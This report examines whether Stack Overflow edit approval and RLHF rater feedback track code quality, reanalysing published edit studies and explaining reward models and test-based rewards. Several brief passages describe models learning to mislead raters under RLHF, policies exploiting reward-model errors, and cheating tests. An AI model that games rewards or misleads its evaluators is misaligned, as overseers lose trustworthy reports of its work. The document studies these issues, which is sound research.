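# Does human approval of code track its quality? Stack Overflow edits and rater feedback for code models

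## How people approve code on Stack Overflow and in model training

Stack Overflow is a public question-and-answer site where programmers post code and revise one another's answers. An *accepted edit* is a revision that became part of a post, whether or not anyone reviewed it first. Companies that build code-writing language models ask people which of a model's outputs is better, or record which outputs users keep, and train the model towards whatever people liked. An *approval signal* is any record that a person accepted, preferred or kept a piece of code. Stack Overflow readers rely on these signals when they copy an answer, as do developers when they decide what a model should learn.

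Mondal and Roy (2025), in *Does Editing Improve Answer Quality on Stack Overflow?*, describe an accepted edit that added a potential weakness to a Python answer. The original answer used `getattr()`, which looks up an attribute of an object and returns a fallback if the attribute is missing, and the fallback relied on multiplication working. Mondal and Roy count two potential cases of CWE-703 in that code, the entry for improper handling of exceptional conditions in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws. The editor made small changes to the wording and added three lines of code that applied the same pattern to an integer, which introduced a third potential weakness.

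The example isn't conclusive. Mondal and Roy look for security weaknesses with Bandit, a program that inspects Python code without running it. In their breakdown, every CWE-703 finding comes from three Bandit rules, one for `assert` statements and two for code that catches an error and silently continues. None of these rules concerns `getattr()`, so either Bandit flagged something else in those lines or the two researchers classified the pattern by hand. A suspicious pattern is also weaker evidence of bad code than a program that fails. Still, someone improved this answer's prose, left its doubtful construction in place, and added another copy of it.

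Does a person's approval of code track the code's quality, and if it does so only for some properties, which ones? In Mondal and Roy's wider results, from 94,994 edited Python answers, many edits left the properties they measured unchanged or worse. The question also matters for language models, because a developer who trains on approval pushes the model towards whatever people happened to notice.

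### How an edit gets into a Stack Overflow answer

Stack Overflow edits are made in three ways, and only one of them involves a *reviewer*, a person who accepts or rejects the edit before it takes effect.

Any user can edit their own answers at any time, and the changes go live at once. Users with at least 2,000 reputation points, which are earned largely from other people's votes, can also edit other people's posts without review. Everyone else, including visitors without an account, can only propose a change to someone else's post. This *suggested edit* waits in a queue until reviewers have voted on it or until the post's owner or a moderator approves or rejects it alone.

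Published descriptions of the vote differ slightly. Mondal and Roy write that at least two of three trusted users must approve. *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (Shanto, Asaduzzaman and colleagues, 2026) gives the current rule, under which two approvals apply the edit and two rejections discard it. These rules are close, because one side always reaches two votes by the third review. In October 2012 Stack Overflow raised the number of required reviews from two to three, though it later went back to two. A moderator on the sister site Server Fault, user9517, recorded the increase at the time and wrote that reviewing had been so poor that there was "even blatant spam getting through". One participant in *review queue vs direct edit*, a discussion on another sister site, blamed poor reviewing on badges, saying that once reviewing earned them, people on the busier sites clicked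 Approve for the badge without paying attention to the edit. This is one user's recollection, but it fits the timing.

Stack Overflow's *new editing badges and enhancements to suggested edits* (2014) says the approval step is meant to resist spammers and vandals and to let experienced users guide newer ones. Stack Overflow's *How do I use the Suggested edits queue?*, which covers the company's private Teams product, says more narrowly that suggested edits should focus on grammar, spelling and formatting and keep the author's intent. Neither statement of purpose mentions running the code.

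An "accepted" edit can mean different things. If the answer's owner made it, the owner preferred the new version. If a high-reputation user made it directly, one experienced person preferred the new version and nobody has since reversed the change. Only a suggested edit needs approval from someone other than the editor, and those reviewers may have agreed only that the change was not vandalism. Mondal and Roy pool all three kinds, comparing the first and latest versions of every Python answer with at least one accepted edit. Their study is therefore good evidence about what survives on the site, but much weaker evidence about how well reviewers vote.

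### How developers turn approval into training

Model developers gather approval deliberately, and then they do arithmetic on it. The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

A developer gives a model that can already write code a prompt, such as a request for a Python function that removes duplicates from a list. The model writes two or more solutions. A *rater*, a person whose judgement of outputs is used to train or evaluate a model, reads them, perhaps runs them, and marks one as better. This produces a *preference pair*, which is two responses to one prompt with a label on the better one. The developer repeats this with many prompts and raters.

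People are far too slow and expensive to judge every output that a training run generates. The developer therefore trains a second network, the *reward model*, to predict the score that people would give. It takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The raters never gave numbers, of course, only choices between two things. The usual bridge from choices to numbers is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

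$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r_\phi(x,y_w)}}{e^{\,r_\phi(x,y_w)} + e^{\,r_\phi(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the response the rater preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ (the sign $\succ$ means "preferred to"). The reward model gives response $y$ the score $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is the network's adjustable weights. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, turns any number $z$ into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $\phi$ to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\ln P$ over all the preference pairs.

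Suppose the reward model scores two versions of the duplicate-removing function at 1.5 and 0.5. The gap is 1, and $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, so the model predicts that raters will choose the first version about 73 times in 100. If the rater chose the first version, the loss on this pair is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If the rater chose the second, the loss is $-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.31$, and training adjusts the scores much more strongly, pushing them towards each other and eventually past each other. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same results, because the prediction and the loss depend only on the gap.

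The formula assigns each response a single score. If a rater picks the faster of two functions without noticing that it pastes raw user input into a database query, the label records the choice but not the reason for it. Training then raises the score for whatever the preferred responses have in common, including unsafe database queries if fast code tends to contain them.

With the reward model fitted, the developer goes back to the language model, which the reinforcement-learning literature calls the *policy*, and trains it to write responses that score well. It isn't free to go anywhere it likes, though. The usual objective charges it for drifting away from where it started:

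$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r_\phi(x,y) \;-\; \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

The policy is $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it generates response $y$ to prompt $x$. A frozen copy of the starting model is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, here over prompts $x$ from a collection $D$ and responses $y$ generated by the policy. The developer chooses the positive number $\beta$, which sets how strongly the objective penalizes drift from the starting model. The average of the logarithm over responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is about 0.23 points of reward for a response that the policy is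 ten times as likely to generate as the starting model is.

The penalty is used because the reward model learned from a limited set of responses, mostly similar to what the starting model would write. Its scores for responses unlike these are unreliable, and an optimiser is very good at finding those whose scores are too high.

### True quality, what raters report, and what the reward model predicts

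*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities. *True quality*, $R^*$, is what the developer wants, such as a program that works, and establishing it typically takes experts with no time limit. The *rater's report*, $R^{\text{human}}$, is what a person with a few minutes and ordinary human weaknesses says about the same output. The *reward model's prediction*, $R^{\text{train}}$, is an automatic substitute for the rater's report and the only one of the three used to train the policy.

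The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues illustrates how much $R^*$, $R^{\text{human}}$ and $R^{\text{train}}$ can differ. They took problems from APPS, a collection of algorithmic coding tasks with an average of 34 unit tests each (a unit test runs code on a chosen input and checks the result), and set $R^*$ to 1 for a program that passed all of its tests. For $R^{\text{human}}$, ten students with Python experience judged programs within ten minutes and could run them if they wished. There were too few human ratings to fit a reward model, so the researchers built a substitute. In a pilot, their subjects had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they set $R^{\text{train}}$ to 1 for any program that passed the two simplest APPS tests for its problem.

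The human judgements correlated at 0.49 with true correctness and at 0.59 with the two-test substitute, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two people judging the same program correlated at 0.63, so the crude two-test substitute predicted a rater's judgement nearly as well as another rater's judgement did. The sample is small and the task is narrow (students had ten minutes for competition-style puzzles), so the exact figures won't carry over to professional engineers reading code they know.

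Stack Overflow has counterparts to the first two. An answer has some true quality, and a reviewer's vote corresponds to the rater's report, though reviewers follow looser instructions and get no bonus for being right. The site has no counterpart to $R^{\text{train}}$ until somebody uses the votes or edits to train a model.

### What "quality" covers, and how tools measure it

Even Wen and colleagues' $R^*$ measures only part of true quality, since a program can pass all 34 tests and still be slow, insecure and unreadable. It makes more sense to speak of *quality dimensions*, which are properties of code that can be measured separately, and *measured quality*, which is a tool's score for the code on one dimension. Large studies use most of the tools below because they are easy to run on thousands of snippets. A *static analyser* is a program that inspects code without running it and flags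 suspected bugs, bad practice or security weaknesses.

| Dimension | What it covers | Kind of tool | What Mondal and Roy used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Whether the code gives the right results | Test suite | Nothing |
| Usability | Whether a snippet parses and runs at all | Parser; timed execution | Python's `ast` module; a run of up to 60 seconds |
| Security | Weaknesses that an attacker could exploit | Static analyser | Bandit |
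| Bugs and code smells | Likely errors; practices that make later changes harder | Static analyser | SonarQube, with 84 bug rules and 159 smell rules for Python |
| Maintainability | How hard the code will be to understand and change | Complexity metrics | Radon |
| Speed | Running time and number of function calls | Profiler | cProfile |
| Readability | How easily another person can follow code or text | Model of human ratings; text formula | Buse and Weimer's model; Flesch Reading Ease |
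| Relevance | How closely an answer's content matches the question | Text-similarity model | Sentence-BERT |

The "Nothing" in the first row is a real gap, because Mondal and Roy checked whether snippets run, and a snippet can run without errors and still return the wrong answer. The omission is understandable, since Stack Overflow answers don't come with test suites, but most editors would probably say they were trying to improve correctness.

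Buse and Weimer's readability model learned from people's ratings of how readable code looked, so it is similar to a reward model. If approval agreed with its score, that would show one kind of human opinion matching a prediction of another. Agreement with a profiler's measurements would be stronger evidence that approval tracks quality, because those measurements don't depend on anyone's opinion of the code.

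Then there is the Maintainability Index, one of the numbers that Radon computes:

$$MI = \max\left[0,\; 100 \cdot \frac{171 - 5.2\ln V - 0.23\,G - 16.2\ln L + 50\sin\sqrt{2.4\,C}}{171}\right]$$

$L$ is the number of lines of code and $C$ is the percentage of comment lines, converted to radians. $G$ is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through the program, which increases with each new `if`. $V$ is Halstead volume, the total number of operators and operands multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct ones. Higher values of the index mean easier maintenance. Both $V$ and $L$ grow as code gets longer, and doubling both while everything else stays the same lowers the index by about 8.7 points (own calculation from the formula). Adding a missing input check therefore lowers the index through both the extra lines and the extra branch, however useful the check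 is. A lower index after an edit may reflect worse quality or just more code.

### Human approval beside automatic checks in 2026

Raters' reports can be unreliable, so developers have an incentive to skip them wherever a program can check the work, as it often can for code. A *verifiable reward* is a training reward that a program computes, such as whether the code passes its tests. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a minimal example that saves the model's code and a test file in a temporary folder, runs pytest (a widely used Python test runner), and returns 1 if everything passes and 0 if anything fails or the run takes more than three seconds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this stage of training, argues for such rewards because a test runner gives the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and can't be swayed by flattery. The guide also acknowledges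 that the task has to be checkable, and that open-ended helpfulness mostly isn't.

Several training reports from 2026 describe using tests to reward code models. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from JetBrains, says the team chose verifiable rewards over RLHF because every prompt in its reinforcement-learning data allows an unambiguous check. This avoids the need for a separate reward model, whose noise could overwhelm the training signal. For the team's own set of realistic coding tasks, the reward is the fraction of tests that pass. *CodeMidas* (2026) also uses test results with no reward model, and *Train What You Deploy* (2026), on a production coding system, uses a pass or fail from pytest. Verifiable rewards are not always reliable, however. *Train What You Deploy* reports that 6.9% of the task instances in its main collection were invalid, most of them because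 they failed their own starting check before any model had worked on them.

The drift penalty has become optional along the way. Mellum 2's developers leave it out and observe that recent large open systems have mostly done the same, whereas Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, kept a KL term when it trained its Composer 2 model. One likely reason for dropping it is that a test result doesn't turn into a guess when the policy wanders off, as a learned score does. (The policy can still find ways to cheat the tests, which is a separate problem.)

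Model training still uses human approval, however. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which builds Alibaba's language models, judges reward signals by whether developers can produce them easily at scale, how much of the user's intent they capture, and whether they remain reliable once a model starts optimising against them. Unit tests are easy to produce at scale and fairly hard to game, but they cover "only a thin layer of intent". Expert human review captures intent and resists gaming, but there will never be enough of it. The team therefore uses tests to reward software repair, an AI judge with scoring guides to reward web pages, and users' reactions to train models for everyday work with a coding assistant.

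People's preferences also enter training when developers write their own idea of good code into the reward, as Cursor did without having raters compare snippets. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward for correctness, succinctness and conformity to software engineering principles, with further rewards for coding style and communication. The team monitored the model during training and added rewards when it picked up habits they disliked, such as leaving long stretches of its reasoning in code comments. These reports cover only a few developers, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google may weigh human preferences differently when training their strongest models.

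Human approval also plays a part when tests grade the code. The Qwen Team builds many of its software-repair tasks from merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project on the code-hosting site GitHub has accepted. An automated pipeline splits each change into the fix and its tests, and keeps the task only if the tests fail on the old code and pass with the fix. A program then computes the model's reward without a human rater, but the tests that define a correct answer come from a change that a maintainer reviewed and accepted.

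## What accepted edits did to measured code quality

Mondal and Roy selected 95,556 answers to Python questions, each with at least one accepted edit, from Stack Overflow's public data dump of January 2025. The dump holds only the current text of each answer, so they extracted the first versions from saved revision-history pages. The first and current versions were identical in 562 answers because later edits had undone earlier ones. That left 94,994 answers to compare.

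They don't explain how they arrived at those 95,556 answers, and there should have been far more to choose from. In *An empirical study of Java code improvements*, Wiratsin, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025) counted 840,132 Python answers that the asker had marked as accepted (which is different from an accepted edit), in data that ends in 2020. Users had edited 41.25% of them, or about 347,000 answers (own calculation).

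The sample also looks heavy on code changes. Mondal and Roy found changed code in 75.2% of the answers that had code both before and after editing. Wiratsin and colleagues report that roughly two thirds of the snippets in edited Python and JavaScript answers were unchanged. The first figure is a share of answers and the second a share of snippets, so they needn't match, but the gap is wide enough that the percentages below may not hold for edited Python answers in general.

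### Which answers each tool could score

Of the 94,994 answers, 79,204 had code in both versions, and the code changed in 59,561 of those. Another 6,789 answers had no code until an edit added some. These edits may be among the most useful on the site, but every code comparison excludes them because there is no earlier code to score.

The complexity metrics and static analysers need code that parses, and 30,113 of the edited snippets parsed in both versions. The profiler also needs the code to run, which only 7,446 snippets (one in eight of those edited) did in both versions. The speed results therefore apply to small self-contained scripts, not to the typical fragment that relies on the asker's own files and variables.

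Whether a snippet parsed also depended on the Python version. Mondal and Roy used Python 3.8, but their sample includes questions tagged Python 2.7, and a Python 2 line such as `print "hello"` is a syntax error in Python 3. About 41% of the first versions failed to parse, and some of them were probably correct when written. Mondal and Roy also checked for another cause of parse failures, non-code text inside the code tags, and found it in only three of 200 random snippets. When they first tried running the code, they hit snippets containing shutdown commands and file deletions, so they filtered out snippets with risky patterns, which removed less than 1% of the data.

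### The results on one scale

Mondal and Roy report an effect size called *Cliff's delta*, which runs from -1 to 1. Draw one first version and one latest version at random, usually from two different answers. Delta is the probability that the latest version has the higher score minus the probability that it has the lower one:

$$\delta = P(X_{\text{latest}} > X_{\text{first}}) - P(X_{\text{latest}} < X_{\text{first}})$$

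Researchers usually call values below about 0.15 in size negligible. Mondal and Roy give the size without the sign.

| Measure | Pairs compared | Better | Worse | Unchanged | Size of delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the question | 94,994 | 53.3% | 38.1% | 8.6% | 0.08 |
| Code parses | 59,561 | 6.0% | 8.6% | 85.4% | not given |
| Code runs | 59,561 | 7.4% | 4.9% | 87.6% | not given |
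| Code readability | 59,561 | 30.0% | 49.7% | 20.3% | below 0.1 |
| Text readability | 69,007 | not given | not given | not given | negligible |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 30,113 | 2% | 15–17% | 81–83% | 0.07 |
| Halstead volume | 30,113 | 6.6% | 30.9% | 62.5% | 0.13 |
| Maintainability Index | 30,113 | 15.4% | 37.5% | 47.1% | 0.09 |
| Bugs (SonarQube) | 30,113 | 3.3% | 8.2% | 88.5% | 0.03 |
| Code smells (SonarQube) | 30,113 | 4.1% | 9.2% | 86.8% | 0.04 |
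| Security weaknesses (Bandit) | 30,113 | 0.5% | 2.8% | 96.7% | 0.01 |
| Function calls | 7,446 | 49.0% | 35.2% | 15.8% | 0.03 |
| Running time | 7,446 | 51.0% | 45.3% | 3.7% | 0.04 |

"Better" and "worse" refer only to the direction each metric moved, so added complexity counts as worse regardless of what the extra code does. The shares for parsing, running, cyclomatic complexity, bugs, smells and security were calculated for this report from the published counts, as was most of the "unchanged" column. These percentages are out of all the snippets the tool could score, whereas Mondal and Roy often use a different base.

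On most of the code measures, the largest group of snippets was unchanged. Among snippets that changed, more got worse than better on every measure except whether the code runs, how many function calls it makes and how long it takes.

The running-time result is close to what timing noise alone would give. The median snippet took 0.2 milliseconds in both versions, and Mondal and Roy don't mention repeating the runs. If you time the same tiny script twice on a desktop computer, either run can be faster, so a split of 51% to 45% is weak evidence for the abstract's claim that edits "optimize performance". Function-call counts are steadier. Calls fell in 49.0% of snippets and rose in 35.2%, but the increases were larger, so the mean rose from 8.6 to 11.4.

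The relevance score also needs careful interpretation, because it measures how similar an answer's content is to the question's, and an answer that simply repeated the question would score highest. The median rose from 0.69 to 0.71. Mondal and Roy also tested the answers that gained relevance and those that lost it as separate groups, and found both changes statistically significant, but sorting answers by the direction of their change makes that result almost inevitable.

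### What the headline percentages count

The abstract gives the security result as "20.5% of edits introduce additional issues", and later work, including that of Wiratsin and colleagues, has repeated it in much the same form. The 20.5% is 441 of the 2,154 snippets that Bandit had already flagged in their first version, not a share of all edited snippets. The headline figures for bugs and code smells are also percentages of snippets already flagged for those problems.

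| | Bugs | Code smells | Security weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged in the first version | 4,292 | 4,461 | 2,154 |
| of which fewer flags later | 990 (23.1%) | 1,227 (27.5%) | 162 (7.5%) |
| of which more flags later | 770 (17.9%) | 729 (16.3%) | 441 (20.5%) |
| Clean in the first version | 25,822 | 25,653 | 27,960 |
| of which flagged later | 1,711 (6.6%) | 2,033 (7.9%) | 401 (1.4%) |
| All snippets: more flags later | 2,481 (8.2%) | 2,762 (9.2%) | 842 (2.8%) |
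| All snippets: fewer flags later | 990 (3.3%) | 1,227 (4.1%) | 162 (0.5%) |

The last two rows are this report's own calculations. They make the security problem look much smaller, since 2.8% of parsable snippets gained a flagged weakness, rather than a fifth. But the edits still don't look good, because about five snippets gained security flags for every one that lost some. For bugs and smells, snippets that started with flags improved more often than they got worse. When clean snippets are included, more got worse than improved, because clean snippets can't improve and there are six times as many of them as flagged ones.

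Snippets that Bandit had already flagged were about 14 times as likely as clean ones to gain a new flag (20.5% against 1.4%). At least part of this gap probably comes from what the snippets do rather than from careless editing. For example, an answer about running shell commands is likely to gain more of them when somebody extends it, and Bandit will flag each one.

Mondal and Roy's breakdown by weakness type adds up to 3,639 security weaknesses before the edits and 4,866 after. Across 30,113 snippets, the mean rose from 0.12 to 0.16 per snippet (own calculation). They report these means as 0.1 and 0.2, and the rounding makes the increase look like a doubling.

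The abstract's figures on broken code mislead in the other direction, by suggesting that edits broke more code than they fixed. It reports that 9% of broken code started to work and 14.7% of working code became unparsable, but there was far more broken code to begin with, so the 9% is 4,437 snippets and the 14.7% is 1,527. The 14.7% also leaves out working snippets that still parsed after the edit but no longer ran. Of the 10,383 snippets that ran at first, 7,446 still ran at the end, so 2,937 had stopped, or 28.3% (own calculation). Edits therefore produced a net gain of 1,500 running snippets, but broke more than a quarter of those that had worked. One further figure can't be right. Mondal and Roy report that 4,390 snippets went from not parsing to running but only 3,544 went from not parsing to parsing, although Python has to parse code before it can run it.

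For cyclomatic complexity, the 32.3% of edits that "increase complexity" are 3,097 of the 9,585 snippets whose first version scored above zero. Even a program with no branches has a complexity of one, so a score of zero probably means that Radon found no function or class to score. The number of snippets scoring above zero rose to 11,048 after the edits, so between 1,463 and 2,070 more snippets must have gone from zero to a positive score. Adding these to the 3,097 gives the 15–17% in the table (own calculation).

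### Longer code collects more warnings

A static analyser searches code for patterns, so it can find more matches simply because there is more code. If an editor adds a second working example to an answer, the count of weaknesses can double even when the new example is exactly as safe as the first. Interpreting a rise in the count therefore requires knowing how much the code grew.

The total number of listed weaknesses rose 34%, from 3,639 to 4,866, while mean Halstead volume rose 58%, from 10.0 to 15.8. Weaknesses per unit of volume fell by about 15% (own calculation), so by that measure the edited code was slightly cleaner than the original.

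That calculation is rough because the two figures come from differently filtered samples. Mondal and Roy removed outliers before averaging complexity scores, whereas the weakness counts are plain totals. Halstead volume is also an odd measure of length. Radon counts arithmetic, comparison and logical operators but ignores ordinary function calls, so a script that opens a file, reads it and prints the contents can score zero. The median snippet has a volume of 4.8, about the same as one operation on two different operands, such as `a + b` ($3\log_2 3 \approx 4.75$), though most of these snippets surely contain more than that. The mean number of function calls rose by 33% among the snippets that ran, and if that is used as the measure of size, the density of weaknesses is flat. The published numbers don't show that the added code was worse than the old code, or reliably show that it was better.

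Research on other languages supports the worry about length. In *A Study of C/C++ Code Weaknesses on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that the number of flagged weaknesses in a snippet tended to rise as the snippet grew. Wiratsin and colleagues ran a style checker over 129 Java snippets before and after editing. By raw count of findings, 25 improved and 20 got worse; per 100 lines of code, 39 improved and 22 got worse. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the edits looked better after correcting for length.

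The total number of weaknesses matters to someone who copies the whole snippet into a program, because they take on every weakness in it. Density is better for judging whether editors write worse code than the people whose code they edit.

Two Bandit rules account for 55% of the increase in weaknesses (own calculation). One flags Python's ordinary random-number functions, which went from 1,511 uses to 1,967, and the other flags `assert` statements, which went from 372 to 588. The random-number functions are dangerous for generating passwords, but many Stack Overflow answers use them to make up sample data, which is harmless. Python skips `assert` statements when it runs in optimised mode, so code should not rely on them for access control, but an editor who adds one to demonstrate that a function works has arguably improved the answer.

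Other increases are harder to excuse. Calls that start a subprocess through the system shell, a common route for command injection, rose from 59 to 94. Uses of `exec`, which runs a string as Python code, rose from 72 to 109, and suspected SQL injections rose from 27 to 35. These numbers are small, but each grew about as fast as weaknesses overall or faster, and readers copy such lines.

### Useful additions that the metrics count as damage

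Wiratsin and colleagues describe a Java example in which a useful input check would worsen the code's score on complexity metrics. An early version of a Stack Overflow answer compared two arrays of bytes without checking whether either was missing, so a missing array could crash the program. The edited version adds two `if` statements that prevent this crash but make the code longer and raise its cyclomatic complexity. When the researchers proposed the change to Bouncy Castle, a widely used cryptography library that contained similar code, its maintainer agreed that the code needed fixing and switched to a different comparison method.

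They also compared the first and latest versions of a larger set of 128 Java snippets on 19 structural measures, such as the number of lines, branches and exception handlers. After correction for the number of tests, none of the 19 differed significantly, though the changes that did occur tended towards more code. Lines rose in 63 snippets and fell in 34, and a proxy for cyclomatic complexity rose in 27 and fell in 13. They conclude that such metrics are a poor guide to whether an edit is useful, because a filter built on them would reject the error handling that human judges considered an improvement. The sample is small, and more than a third of the original 205 pairs dropped out because the two versions wouldn't parse in the same way, but the result gives the objection to Mondal and Roy's complexity results some empirical support.

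The readability scores have a similar problem. Buse and Weimer built their model from ratings of short Java snippets, but Mondal and Roy applied it to Python. It gave a score of exactly zero to 22.3% of the first versions and 26.4% of the latest, which suggests that it was being used well outside its range. In 2011 Daryl Posnett, Abram Hindle and Premkumar Devanbu showed that a much simpler model, built on size and Halstead-type measures, could predict the same ratings. If perceived readability depends largely on size, then most of the 49.7% of snippets that became "less readable" may just have become longer. The mean score on the readability formula for prose, which uses only the length of sentences and words, fell from 72.0 to 69.1, and adding a sentence to explain why the code works could easily cause that drop.

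Mondal and Roy write that edits may add code to provide more functions, and they list differences in behaviour between versions as a threat to their complexity and speed results. They argue that the comparison still holds because both versions answer the same question and the median edit changed only 127 characters. They also inspected 50 random samples by hand and found the code's behaviour and intent unchanged in all of them.

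If that is right, the added complexity had no benefit, and their pessimistic reading is stronger. But it's hard to reconcile with their other results. Of the 59,561 edited snippets, 7,374 went from failing to running or the reverse. A random sample of 50 should include about six such changes (own calculation), and going from a crash to a result is surely a change in behaviour. Perhaps they judged what each snippet was meant to do, which would usually stay the same. That would be a reasonable check, but the longer versions could still handle more inputs, give clearer errors or cover a second case.

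### Why the effect sizes are so small

Every effect size that Mondal and Roy report for a whole sample is negligible by the usual convention. The effects are small partly because of the method, so we can't conclude from them that edits barely improve or worsen code quality.

They used the Mann–Whitney–Wilcoxon test and Cliff's delta. Both treat the first and latest versions as unrelated groups, although each latest version belongs to a particular first version. Suppose relevance scores were spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.9, and every edit raised its answer's score by 0.01. Every answer would have improved, but delta would be only about 0.04 (own calculation), because the answers differ from each other far more than each one changed. A paired test would detect the improvement because it measures the change within each answer. Wiratsin and colleagues used one for their Java snippets.

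Delta is low for the security counts for a different reason. More than 90% of snippets have no flags in either version, so most random draws are ties. Delta is therefore close to the change in the share of snippets with any flag, which rose from about 7% to about 8%. A delta of 0.01 accurately describes that change, but it does not measure how severe the new weaknesses are.

The shares of snippets that improved or got worse are more informative here than the p-values or effect sizes. Almost any difference is statistically significant with tens of thousands of snippets, and unpaired comparisons make almost any effect look small.

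### C and C++ edits removed more weaknesses than they added

Zhang and colleagues had asked the same question about security in C and C++ four years earlier, with more positive results. They used the static analyser Cppcheck to scan 646,716 snippets of at least five lines, in all their versions up to December 2018. It found weaknesses in at least one version of 11,748 snippets. Users had never revised 69% of these. Among the 3,645 that users had revised, the latest version had fewer weaknesses than the first in 33.4% of cases, more in 14.8%, and the same number in 51.7%. Snippets with more revisions were more likely to have improved, but also more likely to have got worse. Of those with one revision, 30.1% improved and 13.3% got worse, compared with 41.8% and 18.9% of those with three or more.

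Mondal and Roy write that their findings align with these. They do align in that most flagged weaknesses survived editing in both languages, but the direction of change differs. The difference is clear when we count only the Python snippets with a flag in the first or latest version, which puts the figures for the two languages on a similar base.

| Study | Language and analyser | Edited snippets with a flag | Improved | Worse | Unchanged |
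|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mondal and Roy | Python, Bandit | 2,555 | 6.3% | 33.0% | 60.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | C/C++, Cppcheck | 3,645 | 33.4% | 14.8% | 51.7% |
| Jallow and Bugiel | C/C++, newer Cppcheck | 5,866 | 3.8% | 2.3% | 93.9% |

The Python row is this report's own calculation. It isn't fully comparable with the C/C++ rows, which also include snippets flagged only in an intermediate version.

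One plausible reason for the difference is that the analysers flag different kinds of problems. More than half of the C and C++ weaknesses were uses of uninitialised memory or variables, and many others were memory leaks and files left open. These faults can make a program visibly misbehave. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 of Cppcheck's flags by hand and judged 85 to be real. Mondal and Roy report no such check for Bandit, whose most common flag is for ordinary random numbers, which work well in most answers. If editors mainly fix visible faults, they would repair the C and C++ code more often and leave the flagged Python code alone.

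The third row comes from *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (Jallow and Bugiel, 2025), which repeated the C/C++ study with data up to June 2022. It found that editing had hardly any effect, though improvements still outnumbered deteriorations. Jallow and Bugiel take this as a sign that results from Stack Overflow become outdated as the site changes. In their example, a snippet with three weaknesses went unedited from 2013 to the end of 2018, when the original researchers collected their data, but by July 2020 an edit had fixed two of them. The same limit applies to Mondal and Roy, whose "latest version" is the latest as of January 2025.

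But the replication differed in method as well as in the age of its data. The original code wasn't available, so Jallow and Bugiel rebuilt the method, dropped the step that identified the programming language, and moved to a newer release of Cppcheck. The newer release raised the number of snippets flagged with at least one weakness more than the newer data did. On the old data, switching releases raised that number by 49%, from 16,533 to 24,699. Keeping the old release and adding four years of data raised it by 24% (own calculations).

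The replication's counts are also inconsistent. It reports that 2,099 of the flagged snippets were clean in their first version, so each must have been revised at least once. Any that became flagged after a single revision belong in the "worse" group, but that group has only 76 snippets with a single revision. The rest would need at least two revisions, but only 1,475 snippets had that many, which leaves at least 548 unaccounted for (own calculation). One possible explanation is that the comparison counted only flagged versions. It would then have missed every edit that removed a snippet's last weakness, because the resulting clean version would have been left out. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the 3.8% is a poor reason to discard the original 33.4%.

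Zhang and colleagues also found that users had revised 31% of flagged snippets, against 20.1% of snippets in general. Part of this gap comes from the definition of flagged, which covers any snippet with a weakness in at least one version. That includes 864 snippets that acquired their first weakness through a revision. Without those, users had revised 25.6% of the snippets that were weak from the start (own calculation). The remaining gap could mean that the community notices weak code and tries to fix it, but the flagged snippets may also have been longer, with more to edit.

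### From surviving edits to approval

Even if these edits were measured perfectly, finding that they made code worse would not show that people approve of worse code, because Mondal and Roy pool reviewed and unreviewed edits. When an author adds a sloppy second example to an old answer, that edit counts as much as one that two strangers voted to approve.

Their comparison of first and latest versions also merges all the edits in between, so good and bad edits may have cancelled out. For example, one editor may have introduced a weakness and the next removed it. This is probably a minor problem for the typical answer, because Wiratsin and colleagues found that the median edited answer in each of Java, Python and JavaScript has two versions, and so only one edit. It matters more for heavily edited answers, one of which had 53 versions, the most of any.

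The lack of data on rejected edits is a more serious problem. If the rejected edits would have added security weaknesses to 10% of snippets, compared with 2.8% for accepted edits, approval would track security quite well, even though the accepted edits made the code slightly worse on average. If the rejected edits would also have added weaknesses to 2.8%, approval would carry no information about security. Mondal and Roy's numbers are the same in both cases, so someone would have to run the tools on rejected edits to tell them apart.

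A small experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to testing the people who approve edits. The researchers picked 40 answers in which Cppcheck had found a weakness, wrote a repair for each, and submitted the repairs as suggested edits. Answer owners or reviewers accepted 25 and rejected 15, mostly because they thought the change belonged in a comment or a new answer. They rejected some repairs even though they had accepted others for the same weakness. This experiment also lacked a comparison group of equally tidy edits that left the weakness in place or added one, so it can't show whether repairs were more likely to be accepted.

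The Java study tested edits on a different group of people, the maintainers of open-source projects. Wiratsin and colleagues began with 140,840 edited Java answers that the askers had accepted and searched 10,673 GitHub projects for code resembling an earlier version of one. They treated the latest version of each answer as the reference, an assumption developers also make when they turn revision histories into training data. The search found 793 matches. Two researchers independently judged whether the newer version would improve the project's code and settled their disagreements with a third. They kept 391 matches, of which 57 were bug fixes and only two concerned security and cryptography. The other 402 were of no use to the projects, in some cases because the edit had only added comments or made another trivial change.

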